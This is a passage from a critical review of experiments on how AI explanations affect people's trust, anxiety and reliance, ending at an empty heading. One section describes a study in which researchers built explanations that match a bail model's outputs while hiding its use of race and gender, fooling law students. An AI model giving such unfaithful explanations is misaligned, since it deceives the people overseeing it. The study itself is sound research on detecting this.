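If people often ignore the reasoning in an explanation, its presence alone might raise trust. Psychologists found something like this long before modern AI. Langer and colleagues asked people at a library copying machine to let a researcher go first. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information, 93% agreed.

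Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea on a mock diet app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. Ten people saw no explanations and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The last ten saw real ones, which mentioned calories and nutritional values and stated how certain the app was. The number who agreed or strongly agreed with two of the statements was:

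| Statement | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| I feel I have understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The empty explanations did nearly as well as the real ones on trust and slightly better on understanding. With ten people per group, these small differences mean nothing, but the gap between some explanation and none is large. All the participants had a background in IT, so ignorance of computers doesn't account for the results. But the real explanations were also fairly thin, so the experiment shows that a vague reason can work about as well as a slightly less vague one. It doesn't show that content is irrelevant.

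Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with no explanation. Otherwise they can't tell whether people responded to an explanation's content or just to receiving one. The experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had no comparison with empty explanations.

A larger experiment that did include a group without explanations had a quite different result. Pias, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The Drawback of Insight*, showed about 225 people 60 blurred photographs, each with a label from a simulated AI system. Some saw only the label, such as "This is a trophy." Others also saw a reason, either that the object looked like a trophy or that it had a gold-coloured cup and a white square base. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the label.

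Both informative and empty reasons lowered agreement among people who were less comfortable with technology and people high in neuroticism (a tendency towards unpleasant emotions such as anxiety). People low in neuroticism agreed about as much with or without a reason. The level of detail made little difference, although the paper's subtitle attributes the effect to "detailed explanations". For each additional point of neuroticism, the effect of a reason on agreement fell by 0.13 points on a seven-point scale for informative reasons and by 0.15 for empty ones.

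Pias and colleagues' results don't support their advice to designers not to give such users explanations. One label in five was wrong, and the analysis combined right and wrong labels, so people who agreed less may have been rejecting mistakes. The researchers also measured agreement with each label, which need not reflect trust in the system.

In other experiments, poor explanations lowered trust in the system. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations for an AI system's guesses about which Eurovision songs had won. Participants mostly relied on their own intuition, and those who saw the explanations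 were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw none.

The results may differ because people check an explanation against what they already know. Eiband and colleagues' participants couldn't check how an app calculates a diet, so almost any reason would satisfy them. Someone looking at a picture can often see that an explanation of its label makes no sense, and people have their own opinions about pop songs. If so, an explanation's content matters most when people can judge it. None of these experiments tested this idea directly.

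### Explanations that leave out the objectionable part

Explanations can mislead even people who know what to look for. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 47 law students which features a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court.

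The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two features. It consisted of readable rules, so students could inspect it directly. An algorithm also produced three summaries of the model, again as lists of rules, which made the same prediction as the model in 97% to 99% of test cases. Forty-one of the students saw either the model or one of the summaries, and said whether they would trust the model enough to put it into use:

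| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| First summary | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Second summary | Included | Included | 10% |
| Third summary | Left out | Included | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough. But trust was low whenever race and gender appeared in the rules and high whenever they didn't, and the students gave this as their main reason. The researchers had warned them that the rules described correlations, not causes.

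A summary can leave out race and still match the model because other features carry the same information. Suppose everyone in one district belongs to one ethnic group and nobody elsewhere does. A model that classes members of this group as risky makes the same predictions as a rule that classes residents of the district as risky. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove the general point with two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that always have the same value. The model predicts 1 when *x*₂ ≥ 0, and the explanation predicts 1 when *x*₁ ≥ 0. They agree on every case, although the explanation leaves out the feature the model uses.

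A company could therefore truthfully advertise that its explanation matches the model's outputs 98% of the time, even if the explanation is unfaithful because it hides what the model relies on. The students' legal knowledge gave them little protection. They knew which features were unacceptable and looked for them, but they couldn't see what the summary had left out. The explanation also didn't change which defendants the model classified as risky.

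The students who saw the model itself trusted it least, with good reason. If researchers counted higher trust as success, they would rate this accurate explanation the worst of the four.

Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest letting users question a model instead of giving them one fixed summary. They let the six remaining students explore different explanations of the same model, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it. Six people are too few to establish much, and the method also relies on users thinking to ask the right question.

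## Do explanations make people less anxious?

People can trust a system and still feel nervous using it, so an explanation that raises trust may not reduce anxiety. Uncertainty reduction theory is one reason to expect explanations to calm people. Researchers first developed it to describe encounters between strangers, and *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) applied it to self-driving cars. A passenger who can't tell what the car will do next has reason to worry. Knowing why it is slowing down makes its behaviour more predictable, and knowing this in advance gives the passenger time to prepare. An explanation might also make people feel more in control, especially if it shows them what they could do to change the outcome.

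But the same information can cause anxiety. An explanation may reveal that the system has made a mistake, or mention a danger that hadn't occurred to the user. A passenger reading a book may not notice the car changing lanes until it announces that there was an obstruction in the road.

### Explaining an AI doctor's diagnosis

Yang and Sundar tested whether explanations calm patients in a preregistered experiment with 346 people. Participants interacted with either a human doctor or an AI doctor, who either explained the diagnosis or didn't. They expected the AI doctor's explanation to reduce state anxiety, the anxiety people feel at that moment. It did for people with high trait anxiety about AI, but people with low trait anxiety felt more anxious when the AI doctor explained its diagnosis. The human doctor's explanation had no significant effect on either group.

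A study that reported only the average effect could have missed this entirely. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that patients' state anxiety, on a scale from 20 to 80, is as follows:

| Patients | No explanation | Explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious about AI | 50 | 44 | −6 |
| Not anxious about AI | 34 | 38 | +4 |

If *p* is the share of patients who are anxious about AI, the average change is

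−6*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 10*p*

In a clinic where 70% of patients are anxious about AI, explanations lower average anxiety by 3 points. If 20% are anxious, the same explanations raise it by 2 points. If 40% are anxious, the average doesn't change, and a researcher might conclude that explanations have no effect on anyone, even though they lower some patients' anxiety and raise others'.

It isn't clear why the explanation made calm people more anxious. They may not have thought about how an AI doctor could go wrong until it described its reasoning. The medical details may also have worried them, but then a human doctor's explanation should have had a similar effect. The human doctor's explanation had no significant effect, but this is only weak evidence that the details weren't the cause, because a real effect can fail to reach significance. The limits of the rating scale alone can't explain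 the result, because calm people are already near the bottom, which could keep their anxiety ratings from falling but wouldn't make them rise.

The experiment's four groups averaged fewer than 90 people each, which makes opposite effects within a group hard to detect, so the finding needs repeating. If it holds, a clinic could do harm by explaining every diagnosis automatically. It could instead let patients choose whether to read the explanation, although those who would benefit may not be the ones who ask.

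*Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians* (2025) reports that explanations improved people's emotional evaluations of a medical consultation whether the diagnosis came from an AI system, an AI system with human involvement, or a human doctor. This may be compatible with Yang and Sundar's finding, because someone can rate a consultation more favourably and still feel nervous. The average rating could also have improved even if a minority of people reacted badly.

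### Self-driving cars that say why they act

Du and colleagues had 32 people ride in a simulated self-driving car. Each person took four rides of six to eight minutes, and on each ride the car reacted to three unexpected events, such as an approaching police vehicle. On one ride it explained nothing. On another it gave a short explanation, such as "Rerouting, traffic reported ahead," seven seconds before acting. On a third it explained within a second after acting. On the remaining ride it explained what it intended to do and asked for permission.

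Participants trusted the car most when it explained its actions before taking them. The researchers also measured anxiety by asking participants how fearful, afraid, anxious and uneasy they felt. Anxiety did not differ significantly between the rides, even when participants could veto the car's actions. They considered the car that asked for permission less intelligent than the one that explained and then acted, so the benefit of more control may have come with doubts about the car's competence.

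This result doesn't show that explanations never reduce passengers' anxiety. Average anxiety across the rides was only 2.59 on a scale from 1 to 7, which left little room for it to fall. By the researchers' calculation, the experiment had a 92% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but it could easily have missed a small one. It could also have missed opposite effects in nervous and calm passengers. The events also differed between the rides, so any calming effect of the explanations is hard to separate from how alarming the events were. For example, a vehicle swerved ahead of the car on the ride without explanations, while an oversized vehicle blocked the road on the ride with early explanations.

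An earlier simulator study by Koo and colleagues did find that explanations given before the car acted reduced drivers' anxiety and increased their sense of control. Du and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because of who was driving. Koo and colleagues' participants were partly in control of the car, which braked automatically when a crash was imminent. Drivers whose car suddenly overrides them may need an explanation more than passengers who never expected to do anything. This is plausible, but neither study compared the two situations directly.

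The wording of an explanation can also affect people's feelings. Jin, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, showed 270 people short videos of a self-driving car following another vehicle, changing lanes or braking in an emergency. Each person saw one of these situations in three versions. In the first, the car only stated what it was doing. In the second, it also gave a reason in neutral language, and in the third, it gave the same reason with soothing, sympathetic words.

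Compared with no reason, the neutral reason lowered perceived risk by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, and the soothing one lowered it by 0.34. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance. The neutral reason also improved people's emotional experience by 0.19 points, and the soothing one by 0.37. The soothing version contained no extra information about the car, so roughly half of its emotional benefit came from its tone. A company could placate passengers this way, as Lipton warned, without making the car any safer or helping them understand it.

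These results come from videos lasting 15 to 25 seconds, and perceived risk is not the same as anxiety. Jin and colleagues also wrongly cite Du and colleagues as finding that early explanations reduce anxiety.

### When an explanation reveals mistakes

A self-driving car may mistake a pedestrian for a cyclist and still stop correctly. If it announces that it is stopping for a cyclist, passengers learn of a mistake they would not otherwise have noticed. In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) studied how passengers react to learning of such mistakes. They had 39 people wear virtual-reality headsets in a driving simulator for three rides of about four minutes each.

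On one ride, the car gave vague explanations. It called pedestrians "road users", everything from bicycles to cars "vehicles", and traffic lights "traffic signs", without mentioning the lights' colour. These descriptions were too general to reveal any mistakes. On the other two rides, the car gave specific explanations, such as "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane." On one of these rides, 1 of the 22 explanations contained a mistake, such as calling a car a van. On the other, 12 of 24 did. The researchers made sure the mistakes never affected the driving, so the car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on every ride.

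Participants then rated how safe and how anxious they had felt, and whether they had felt like taking control, which the experiment didn't allow. The average ratings, from 1 to 7, were:

| Explanations | Perceived safety | Anxiety | Wish to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

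Passengers were significantly more anxious when half of the explanations were wrong than on either of the other rides. They also felt significantly less safe on that ride than when only one explanation was wrong. They wanted to take over significantly more than with vague explanations, but not significantly more than with specific ones that were mostly right.

Specific explanations with a single mistake made people feel as safe as vague ones did, although Omeiza and colleagues had expected vague explanations to make people feel safer by hiding mistakes. Average anxiety was only 0.02 points higher with vague explanations than with mostly correct ones, which is far too small a difference to support their suggestion that vagueness itself caused some anxiety.

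Participants' comments help explain the ratings. After the ride with many mistakes, eight people mentioned feeling anxious, compared with two after each of the other rides. One wanted to look at the buildings but kept watching the road to make sure the car was making the right decisions. Another felt less anxious with the vague explanations because they were always correct, and mistakenly thought this meant the car understood its surroundings better. But six others found the vague explanations unintelligible, and one wanted to know whether the light was red or green.

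Passengers had some reason to worry about the mistakes. The researchers knew that these were harmless, but a passenger whose car identifies a green light as switched off can't be sure that it will handle the next junction correctly. As with trust, the best level of anxiety depends on how good the system is. If a car often misidentifies what it sees, vague explanations may keep passengers calm only by hiding errors that would have warned them.

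The experiment doesn't show whether explanations calm people more than no explanations, because the car gave explanations on every ride. It also doesn't show how many wrong explanations it takes to make passengers anxious. One in 22 had no visible effect and one in two clearly did, so the threshold could lie anywhere in between.

### Explanations that people can use

How easy an explanation is to use may also affect people's feelings. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked 118 people, nearly all without healthcare experience, to predict whether an AI system would diagnose pneumonia from each of 12 chest X-rays. One group saw counterfactual images, versions of the X-rays altered so that the system would give the opposite diagnosis. Another saw heat maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which scores how much individual pixels contributed to the output.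 A third saw the patches that LIME identified as important.

Participants then rated their anger, happiness and relaxation during the task. Those who saw counterfactual images were less angry (*d* = 0.83) and more relaxed (*d* = 0.96) than those who saw LRP heat maps. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a random person from the counterfactual group would be more relaxed than a random person from the LRP group about 75% of the time. These two groups did not differ significantly in happiness, and the counterfactual and LIME groups did not differ significantly in any of the three emotions.

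The likely reason is that the counterfactual images were more useful. The system based its diagnoses on cloudy areas in the lungs. A heat map could show which areas mattered but not that cloudiness was what mattered about them, while an altered image showed the lungs becoming cloudier or clearer. People who saw the counterfactual images predicted the system's diagnoses much more accurately than people in either of the other groups. They were also more confident that they could use the explanations to detect pneumonia in future, which fits the idea that a good explanation gives people a sense of control.

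But the experiment may have caused some of the anger. Participants found out after each X-ray whether they had predicted the diagnosis correctly, and they earned a bonus only if they got at least eight right. People who kept failing with a confusing heat map had good reason to be annoyed, whatever they thought of AI. A patient reading about their own diagnosis is in a very different position. Mertes and colleagues showed that some explanations are more pleasant to work with than others, but they didn't measure anxiety or include a group without explanations, so they couldn't show that explanations calm people.

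### Learning how AI works in general

People can also learn about AI without receiving an explanation of any particular system or output. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports that 64% of 301 people surveyed online predicted that those who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who know more about AI.

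The researchers found the opposite in most of their studies. They first compared 27 countries. They measured AI talent with an index based on job titles, programming activity and coursework, and receptivity with a survey of whether residents thought AI products made life easier and had more benefits than drawbacks. People were less receptive to AI in countries with more AI talent, even after the researchers adjusted for income, education and life expectancy. This is only indirect evidence about individuals, because a country can have many AI specialists while most of its residents know little about AI.

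The other six studies tested people's knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Among 234 American undergraduates, those who scored lower were more willing to use a chatbot for their assignments. Among 401 people online, lower scorers reported having used AI tools more often in the previous six months. Among 1,006 people representative of the American population, lower scorers were more inclined to let AI rather than a human do tasks such as inventing a recipe or a funny story.

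Tully and colleagues argue that AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works. People who think that telling a joke requires a sense of humour may be amazed when a machine does it, but they are likely to be less impressed if they know that a language model can produce jokes by learning patterns from text. In the American study, people with lower scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and this statistically accounted for part of their greater receptivity.

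To test this further, the researchers asked another 1,006 people about ten tasks. Some seemed to require human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, and others didn't, such as checking facts for a news outlet. Each additional correct answer on the 17-question knowledge test went with a change in preference for AI, measured on a seven-point scale, of -0.12 points for the first kind of task and +0.08 points for the second. People who know more about AI seem to be less attracted to it when its appeal depends on its seeming human, but they aren't against it in general.

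### Why people who want to use AI may still fear it

In one study of 1,000 people, Tully and colleagues found that participants with lower scores on the knowledge test were more receptive to AI, but also more afraid of it and less convinced of its abilities. They asked how much participants feared that AI would turn against humans, make them obsolete, or make them lose their humanity or their ability to connect with each other. Someone with five fewer correct answers out of 17 would, on average, be 0.2 points more receptive and 0.45 points more fearful on seven-point scales.

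These results are compatible because several feelings influence whether people want to use AI. Fear and doubts about its abilities discourage people who know little about it, but awe attracts them, apparently enough to outweigh both. When the researchers adjusted for fear and for beliefs about AI's abilities, the link between low knowledge and receptivity became stronger, as expected if fear and doubt were holding these people back. Someone can be eager to try a chatbot while fearing where the technology is heading, or be unafraid of it and see no reason to use it.

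If knowledge causes these differences, teaching people about AI would make them calmer but less enthusiastic, and a company that judged its lessons by whether people then used its products would consider them a failure. But Tully and colleagues only measured what people already knew, so their results don't show what teaching would do. Cadario and colleagues found that briefly explaining one medical algorithm made people more willing to use it. Knowing what a particular system does may have different effects from knowing how AI works in general.

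Two surveys of Chinese university students also found that those with higher AI literacy trusted AI more. *The influence of college students' AI literacy on perceived usefulness* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 563 undergraduates. Those with higher literacy also found AI more useful and were less anxious about it, with a correlation between literacy and anxiety of −0.49 among humanities and social science students and −0.50 among natural science students. *Psychological predictors of continued ChatGPT use among university students* (Hu, 2026) surveyed 450 students who already used ChatGPT and found that the link between literacy and trust was weaker among anxious students.

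Both surveys are consistent with Tully and colleagues' finding that people who know less tend to be more fearful, or at least don't trust AI more. But Li and colleagues' results contradict theirs on whether such people find AI attractive. One possible reason is that both student surveys measured literacy by asking students to assess themselves, not by testing them. One of Hu's statements was "I can assess the trustworthiness of the information ChatGPT provides." Someone who agrees may have this skill or may just be confident, and confident people can be expected to report less anxiety and more trust. Tully and colleagues criticise earlier research for relying on such self-assessments.

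The correlations also don't show what causes what. Learning about AI might reduce anxiety, or anxious people might avoid learning about it. The questionnaire that Li and colleagues used includes anxiety about learning to use AI as part of AI anxiety, which makes some correlation with literacy almost certain. A third factor, such as general confidence with technology, could influence both. Students' field of study is a less likely explanation, because the correlation was almost the same within each group.

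The two surveys also differ in how they relate literacy, anxiety and trust. Li and colleagues treat anxiety as a result of low literacy and ask how trust changes that relationship, whereas Hu treats trust as a result of literacy and asks how anxiety changes the relationship. Each arrangement fits its own data, and Hu acknowledges that a survey at a single time cannot establish the order. Hu's survey also left out students who had never used ChatGPT, who may include those most anxious about it. Researchers could test whether knowledge calms people by teaching a randomly chosen group of students about AI and later comparing their anxiety with that of students who hadn't yet taken the course.

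### Fears that an explanation doesn't address

Even an excellent course or explanation can address only some of the reasons people are anxious about AI. Yang and Sundar start from the idea that people are often anxious because they can't see how AI works, and an explanation is a reasonable response to that. But people also fear losing their jobs, and an explanation of a system's decision doesn't tell them whether their employer will replace them.

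Researchers can miss this distinction when they add scores for different fears together. Li and colleagues' anxiety questionnaire has 21 items, each scored from 1 to 5. Eight are about learning to use AI and six are about losing jobs to it. Suppose one student scores 5 on all six items about jobs and 1 on the rest, for a total of 6 × 5 + 15 × 1 = 45. Another scores 4 on all eight items about learning and 1 on the rest, which also totals 8 × 4 + 13 × 1 = 45. Lessons in using AI might relieve most of the second student's anxiety, but the first student's would probably remain because it isn't about a lack of understanding.

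Patients have a similar mixture of worries. *The AI Use in Healthcare Anxiety Scale (AI-HAS) for Adult Patients* (2026) lists concerns about the safety of diagnoses, patients' autonomy, the cost of healthcare and the protection of personal information. An explanation of a diagnosis could help patients judge whether the diagnosis makes sense, but it wouldn't help them find out what the hospital will charge or who will see their records.

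A good explanation could even make some people more anxious. A radiologist who sees how a system found a tumour they had missed may worry less about the patient but more about their own job.

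## Do people trust the right answers?

An explanation can make people calmer or more trusting and still lead them to worse decisions. To improve reliance, it has to help them accept a system's right answers and reject its wrong ones. Many designers hoped that explanations would do this, because the reason given for a wrong answer should often look wrong too. Overreliance, which means accepting wrong answers, was a central concern in two experiments from 2021. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) discuss both in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*.

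In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues used tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good, such as judging whether a review was positive. In most earlier studies the AI had been much better than the people, so an explanation could raise scores just by persuading them to accept all of the AI's answers. Here, explanations made people accept more of the AI's right answers and more of its wrong ones, and did not improve accuracy. Even explanations written by humans had this effect.

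In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues tested ways to make people think before accepting an answer, such as delaying the AI's explanation. With these methods, participants accepted fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

### Medical students with an AI adviser

In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues measured the benefit and the harm separately. They gave 257 medical students in China 15 clinical cases each, with five possible diagnoses per case. The students divided 100 points among the diagnoses by likelihood, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. Some students saw only the advice, while others also saw the clinical reasons for it, such as the patient's symptoms and test results. The advice was right 73.4% of the time. Students earned the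 most, on average, by giving honest estimates.

The paper defines accuracy as the share of points a student gave to the correct diagnosis. After the advice, the averages were:

| GPT-4o's advice | Without explanation | With explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| Wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

The abstract gives different figures, a gain of 4.3 points when the advice was right and a loss of 4.6 when it was wrong. Weighting these by how often each happened gives a much smaller net benefit than the 3.2 points that the paper reports:

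0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6 ≈ 1.9

The 3.2 comes from another pair of estimates, a gain of 6.0 and a loss of 4.4:

0.73 × 6.0 − 0.27 × 4.4 ≈ 3.2

These are close to the differences in the table, which give 3.3. None of the paper's tables gives 4.3 and 4.6 as the overall effects. The paper is an unfinished draft, with one heading still marked "OLD", so the abstract may still contain numbers from an earlier analysis. The figure of 3.2 has better support.

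Across all cases, students averaged about 68% accuracy without explanations and 71% with them. Both figures are less than the 73% or so they would have averaged by always putting all 100 points on GPT-4o's first choice. The explanations' whole net benefit could therefore have come from students copying GPT-4o more closely, without anyone getting better at judging its advice.

If the effects stay the same size, explanations raise average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than 4.4 ÷ (6.0 + 4.4) ≈ 42% of the time. This casts doubt on the paper's recommendation to show explanations only when the AI is more than 85% confident. Khanna and colleagues assume that this would cover 45% of cases, and that the AI would be right in 91% of those. With their own average effects, the gain would be

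0.45 × (0.91 × 6.0 − 0.09 × 4.4) ≈ 2.3

Using a threshold to choose which cases to explain gains less than the 3.2 points from explaining every case. The higher estimate of 3.8 points depends on the assumption that explaining fewer than half the cases would keep nine-tenths of the benefit for correct advice. A threshold could still make sense if talking a doctor out of a correct diagnosis does more harm than talking one into it does good.

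### Did the students overrate the AI?

To find out whether the students relied on GPT-4o too much, Khanna and colleagues compared them with an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose a student gives a diagnosis the probability *p*, and an AI with accuracy *μ* then recommends it. If the AI's mistakes fall evenly on the four other diagnoses, the student's new probability should be

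*pμ* / (*pμ* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *μ*)/4)

A student who started at 10% should move to about 55% if the AI is right 73% of the time. A student who moves to 80% instead is behaving as if the AI were right 90% of the time. By working backwards like this, the researchers estimated how accurate the students implicitly took GPT-4o to be:

| GPT-4o's advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
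| Right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| Wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

All four figures exceed GPT-4o's true accuracy of 73%. When its advice was right and came with an explanation, students acted as if it were 15 points more accurate than it was, but they already overrated it by 11 points without an explanation.

Some of this may have been reasonable. Students were told only that the AI's accuracy was above 70%, so they could reasonably have assumed 80%. The formula also accounts only for which diagnosis the AI recommended. If the explanation reminds a student of a relevant symptom, the student should move further than the formula allows. Neither point applies to wrong advice, which a discerning student would have treated as less reliable than average. Explanations hardly improved discernment by this measure, since the gap between right and wrong advice grew only from 8 points to 9.

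The harm was clearest among students who had the correct diagnosis before GPT-4o gave them a wrong one. They began with about 80% of their points on the correct diagnosis. Unexplained advice reduced this to 36%, and explained advice to 21%, so most of the drop came from the advice itself. When students were wrong and GPT-4o was right, explanations raised final accuracy from 75% to 88%.

These two effects appeared when students were grouped by whether their first diagnosis was right, although the paper's introduction attributes them to students who were unsure of themselves. When Khanna and colleagues grouped students by confidence, the least confident quarter lost 3.7 points from explanations of wrong advice, less than either middle quarter lost. Their claim that uncertain doctors are the most vulnerable therefore has little support.

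Showing uncertainty only partly protected students from wrong advice. Some students saw a single recommended diagnosis, while others saw probabilities for several. When the advice was wrong and unexplained, students who saw probabilities kept 18% of their points on the correct diagnosis, compared with 10% for the others. With explanations, the figures were 12% and 7%. A convincing explanation may make people forget that the AI's advice was uncertain.

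### The average across many experiments

One experiment with students can't show what explanations usually do. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled results from 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI). All of them measured how often people chose the right answer in classification tasks. Haag made two comparisons:

| Explained AI compared with | Participants | Average effect (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
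|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI without explanations | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen person using an AI that explains its answers outperforms a randomly chosen person without AI about 64% of the time. They outperform someone using the same AI without explanations about 53% of the time. Most of the benefit evidently comes from the AI's answers rather than its explanations.

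Even the small benefit of explained over unexplained AI may be overestimated. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which is how far flaws in its design or reporting could have distorted the result. Some studies did not report how they assigned people to groups, and some excluded participants afterwards. Compared with unexplained AI, the average benefit of explanations was 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in those at high risk. The low-risk average was indistinguishable from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. In the comparison with no AI, studies at higher risk of bias did not report larger gains.

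The kind of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02.

In an earlier analysis of nine articles, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) estimated the advantage over unexplained AI at 0.07, almost the same as Haag's estimate. They had data from only 999 people for this comparison, and the confidence interval ran from −0.15 to 0.30, so the advantage was not statistically significant. Additional studies have since made the estimate more precise but not much larger.

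An average effect on accuracy can't show whether people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because gains from accepting more right answers can offset losses from accepting more wrong ones.

### When checking is worth the effort

The results vary enough between experiments that explanations probably help in some conditions. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is partly a choice, though not necessarily a conscious one. People can accept the AI's answer, work out the answer alone, or use the explanation to check the AI, and they weigh the effort of each option against its likely benefit.

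A simple calculation illustrates the idea. Suppose a right answer earns £1 and the AI is right 80% of the time. Someone who always accepts its answers earns 80p per question on average. Someone who catches and corrects every mistake earns £1, so checking is worthwhile only if the effort costs them less than 20p. In general, it pays to check when

value of a right answer × chance that the AI is wrong > cost of checking

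If the AI is right 99% of the time, checking is worth only 1p. People therefore have less reason to check as systems improve, and may miss most of the remaining mistakes.

An explanation can reduce overreliance by making the AI's answer easier to check, but it has little effect if reading it takes as much effort as doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why explanations didn't reduce overreliance in many earlier experiments. In a reading comprehension task, for example, reading the AI's reasoning takes about as long as reading the passage itself.

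The researchers tested the theory with mazes. In the first experiment, 340 people chose which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half of them also saw an explanation, which was the AI's path highlighted in the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, and noticing this was much easier than solving a large maze. In the hardest mazes, which measured 50 squares by 50, the explanations reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. They made no clear difference in the easy mazes, as predicted, or in the medium ones, where the researchers had expected an improvement.

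Further experiments also fitted the theory. Overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check, such as a highlighted path instead of written directions. It also fell when people could earn more for a right answer. These results are good evidence that effort and reward affect reliance. But in the first experiment, the explanation for every wrong answer contained a visible mistake, whereas the explanation for a wrong diagnosis can describe the patient's symptoms accurately.

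### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Describing how the AI reached the answer is usually not enough.

Two explanations can both highlight text but differ in how easily the reader can check the answer. When someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, an AI can answer "Ulm" and highlight the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so. The reader can check the answer in seconds. When an AI judges a film review to be positive, it may highlight the praise for the special effects. The reader can see why the AI might have thought this, but has to read the rest of the review to discover that the reviewer hated the film.

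Feature attributions usually resemble the second case. They can sometimes expose an obvious fault, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. More often, the AI is wrong for a believable reason. It may also be right for a bad reason, and someone who notices the flaw may then reject a correct answer. No explanation can let people verify a forecast beforehand. For example, nobody can confirm from a defendant's record that he will reoffend.

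On this account, faithfulness also matters less for a single decision. Even an unfaithful explanation is useful if the reader can use it to check the answer. Someone looking for faults in the model itself would need a faithful explanation.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answers. The person and the AI together did better than either alone in all five cases with verifiable explanations, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people did just as well when they saw the AI's answers and confidence without explanations. Two of the three come from Bansal and colleagues.

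The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the studies after the results were known, and there were only five successes. They also describe verifiability as a matter of degree, so people could disagree about how to classify a given explanation. A stronger test would have independent judges rate how verifiable each explanation was before anyone knew how well people had performed with it.

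### How long people look at explanations

The maze experiments suggest that people will check an explanation if the benefit justifies the effort. In a more ordinary task, many people barely looked at the explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed decisions by 283 people about whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice from a table of information about each student, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Some saw no explanation, while the rest saw how much each feature had counted towards the suggestion, shown as highlighting in the table, a bar chart or text.

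People spent less than five seconds on the second step in 44.8% of cases. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. Accuracy still rose from 65.5% on the first choice to 72.3% on the final one, so people weren't simply careless. But the AI was right about 73% of the time, so they would have done just as well by always following it.

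When the AI agreed with their first choice, people took only about half as long over the second step and changed their answer in fewer than 1% of cases. The AI had also agreed with everyone's first choice in the case with the hidden instruction. The shorter time fits the cost-benefit account, because checking seems to have little benefit when the AI confirms what a person already thinks. It also means explanations are unlikely to expose mistakes that the person and the AI share.

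When people disagreed with the AI, they had a reason to look more closely but couldn't always tell who was right. They switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and 34% of the time when it was wrong and they were right. People spent about four times as long on the second step with a text explanation as with none, partly because text takes longer to read. Among those with no experience of AI, text explanations persuaded 77% to switch when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong.

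Whether people could check the AI's answer explains this better than how much effort they made. The explanations listed what had influenced the forecast, such as a student's grades, so careful readers learned more about the AI's reasons but still couldn't check whether the student would graduate. The evidence is tentative because Spillner and colleagues chose these analyses after seeing the data and did not statistically test the differences between the smaller groups.

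### A mistake that people could have caught

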